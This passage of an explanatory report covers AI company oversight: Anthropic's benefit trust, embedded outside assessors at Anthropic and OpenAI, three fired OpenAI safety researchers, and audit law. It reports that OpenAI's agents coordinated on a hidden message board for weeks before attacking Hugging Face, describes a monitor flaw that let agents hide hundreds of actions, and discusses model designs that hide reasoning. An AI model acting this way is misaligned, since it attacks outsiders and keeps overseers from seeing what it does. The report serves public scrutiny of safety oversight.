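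Defenders also value stability. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, praised the effort but told TheWrap that she could see a similar crisis happening at Anthropic.

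Critics worry about the same feature that reassured those investors. If outsiders cannot suddenly remove the chief executive, a badly informed board is less likely to wreck the company, but a well-informed board may act too late. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, calls the trust "watered down", according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The new rules for the seventh seat support that description.

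*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complains more broadly that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders dislike. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't prove that the trust is powerless. Like OpenAI's safety committee, the trust may influence plans before anyone has to object. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking skills, and decided not to build image and video generators. The trustees may have encouraged these decisions, or the founders may have made them without pressure.

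Even the trust's appointments can be hard to trace. When Anthropic announced that Liddell was joining the board, it did not say who had chosen him, so loops had to infer by elimination that the trust had. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the trustees choose directors without knowing which ones they chose.

The trustees also depend on Anthropic for information. They advise its leaders on AI risks, but presumably learn most of what they know about those risks from the same leaders. *The Filing*, from thesythesis.ai, claims that the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. If that is correct, the trustees can check what management tells them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has access to Anthropic, could provide another check if its findings reached the trustees unedited.

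They would still need someone who can interpret the results. By October the trust had not elected any AI safety researchers to the board, so the trustees could nominate one for the seventh seat. The founders' committee would have to agree, but several founders are AI researchers and would find it awkward to reject a well-qualified colleague.

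## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee get most of their information about their companies' models from the people who run those companies. An embedded assessor could tell them more. Such an assessor belongs to an outside organisation but works inside a developer, with access to its systems or staff. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of these assessors "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

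Amodei wanted the assessors to verify that a developer keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine both how it trains models and the finished product. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. By mid-November both companies had announced programmes, but only Anthropic's came close to this description.

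### What outside testers could see before

OpenAI says outsiders have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it remote access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

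METR reviewed chapters of Anthropic's risk reports. It judged whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and whether the reasoning supported each major claim, and it said whether it agreed. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

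Remote testing can show how a model responds to a tester, but it shows much less about what models do inside the company. OpenAI's agents used their improvised message board for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and no outsider testing a model remotely would have found it.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers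 employee-level access*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the models' internal design) remain off limits.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly challenge them without revealing what they cover. Anthropic may have agreed to some of these terms late. Reuters reported that week that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had called on developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

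Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only assessor in the highest:

- In the first tier, assessors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

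SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report, and it still needs the company's permission to publish, even though these weapons are among the gravest risks. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

METR published reviews of two other chapters of the same report on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic wrote that report before it let METR's team in, so the reviews are at best a partial test of the new agreement.

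### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI had tried embedding outsiders before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

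The assessors found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The assessors could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

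That same summer, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site over three visits. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered far less reliable than human researchers. Their report still had a large effect. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was so alarmed by it that he publicly resigned within days and warned that AI might wipe out humanity.

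### OpenAI's November programme

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It gets selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and will publish two reports.
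- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can sample versions of the model and records of what it did, and sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A further eight weeks, with broader access, may follow in early 2027.
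- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some.

These projects are useful, but none covers the first job on Amodei's list, which is checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system (NPR, via Boise State Public Radio). OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet.

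Apollo Research negotiated the clearest published terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months and that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

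Employees' statements to Apollo are harder to publish. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for two weeks. Apollo can report this if it verifies it independently, for example from the monitoring records, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an assessor without the relevant records may be unable to report the most important thing it has heard.

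| | METR at Anthropic | Summer pilot at OpenAI | November programme at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | About what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Internal code and documentation | Selected models and records for each task |
| Staff | Encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Some technical staff | Pre-approved contacts at Apollo and Transluce |
| Internal messages | Unclear | Unclear | No access to Slack |
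| Publication | Narrow redactions that METR can challenge | A broad summary, with redactions METR could not disclose | Redactions by OpenAI, which Apollo can explain |
| Who pays | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Three researchers lose their jobs

The assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In September, OpenAI's security team asked three of the company's safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

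OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and researchers read it to find out what a model is trying to do. Balesni had been urging companies not to adopt designs that would hide this reasoning, and Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

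OpenAI says it fired the researchers because they violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and not for raising safety concerns. They reject this account, and several points remain in dispute:

- **What they shared.** All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and that the company never explained in writing what they had supposedly mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.
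- **How they communicated.** Korbak says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by dealing with an outsider "through unsanctioned channels". He and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders also cited their disappearing messages. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings.
- **Wang's access to an executive's email.** Wang says OpenAI told her this was why it fired her. She had received access for recruiting work, asked the company to remove it, and reported the mistake when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.
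- **Who leaked the story.** Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information, and the three researchers deny being the source.

Wiblin thinks the differing explanations were probably pretexts. That is possible, but three people who lost their jobs on the same day could have broken different rules. OpenAI may also be unable to describe the information publicly without revealing it.

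In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its internal Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged OpenAI to keep Altman's promise to outside assessors, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. The Safety and Security Committee could test OpenAI's account of the firings without exposing any secrets by examining the evidence from the internal investigation itself.

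Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, but the fear is plausible even if the firings were justified. By the researchers' account, staff were still working out the rules for dealing with METR during the investigation. Employees unsure of the limits will find it safest to tell an assessor as little as possible.

Before the firings, Korbak had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Being in charge of research gave her good reason to protect its secrets, but she was also in charge of safety, which gave her good reason to let outsiders look.

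### Better information or gradual capture?

Working inside a company seems to help assessors find problems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, much as the summer pilot later did at OpenAI. A tester with only remote access to a model could hardly have examined these systems.

However, the companies had good reason to welcome these findings, since they could fix the flaws before anyone exploited them. A finding that a manager ignored a warning, or that the company broke a public commitment, would test an assessor's independence much more.

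Gyges argues that METR would fail that test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. He also considers METR too small for the job. He wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, so he could not consider METR's publication rights.

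People also move between assessors and developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, which Apollo is now assessing, and METR has since hired Greenblatt. An assessor who hopes to get a job at the company may soften a criticism without noticing.

But the same ties can also help assessors get information, because an engineer is more likely to confide in someone they know and respect. Korbak and his co-authors wrote that close communication with outsiders was essential to building trust during the Hugging Face investigation. The field is so small that banning such ties would exclude many of the best assessors. METR could instead disclose the relevant relationships, rotate staff through Anthropic's offices, and have colleagues based outside the company review the team's drafts. A waiting period before an assessor can work for the company would also help.

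The length of an assignment also matters. In six weeks, Transluce's team will have little time to become loyal to OpenAI, but also little time to learn where the problems are. If METR's team stays at Anthropic for years, it will have time to learn this but may become loyal to the company.

### Protection for an unwelcome finding

An assessor with its own funding can afford to lose a client. In August, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it should not need fees from any one developer. Goodfire's position looks more commercial. According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though its work for OpenAI still resembles a contractor's more than an auditor's.

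The next protection is the right to publish, which is much stronger in Anthropic's agreement with METR than in the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot. Redactions are sometimes necessary. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation with access to several developers would be an attractive target for spies. Readers can judge how much to trust the rest of a report if they know that a passage is missing and whether the assessor objected.

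The ban on examining model architecture could be a more serious limit, because the dispute at OpenAI is about whether new designs will hide a model's reasoning from the people who monitor it. An assessor could partly check for this without seeing the design, by testing whether successive models' written reasoning still predicts what they do. Apollo plans to examine whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. But such tests can reveal a decline only after the company has built the model.

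Gyges's best point is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A government supervisor can stay in a bank even if the bank disliked the last report, whereas METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic could strengthen its promise by agreeing to give several months' notice before ending the arrangement and to let METR publish a final report on what it had seen.

### Making outside review compulsory

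The Trump administration has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls" and that its November programme supports this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

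"Independent" could mean many things here. Anthropic's fairly strict standard says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An assessor that got most of its income from OpenAI would fail that standard, but OpenAI could still describe it as independent. Both companies also choose their own assessors, and a developer that disliked a report could legally choose a different assessor the next year.

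States can require outside review by law. Unlike the accord, such a requirement takes away the developer's choice of whether to be audited. Illinois has an audit law, and California's 2026 laws on AI auditing include a registry of auditors. A registry identifies auditors but does not by itself make them independent of the developer. As in Gujarat, certified auditors may still be lenient if the companies they audit choose and pay them.

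Federal law could also override state AI laws. Wiblin expected Anthropic's leaked draft bill to do this to most of the leading ones in California, Illinois and New York. The draft bans fees that depend on the result, but a company could still reward an assessor for a favourable conclusion with another contract the next year.

In a compulsory audit, the auditor would also need a legal right of access to staff and records, and employees would need protection. The law could let employees speak to the auditor in private and forbid the company from punishing them for honest answers, while still penalising anyone who passes trade secrets to a rival or the press.
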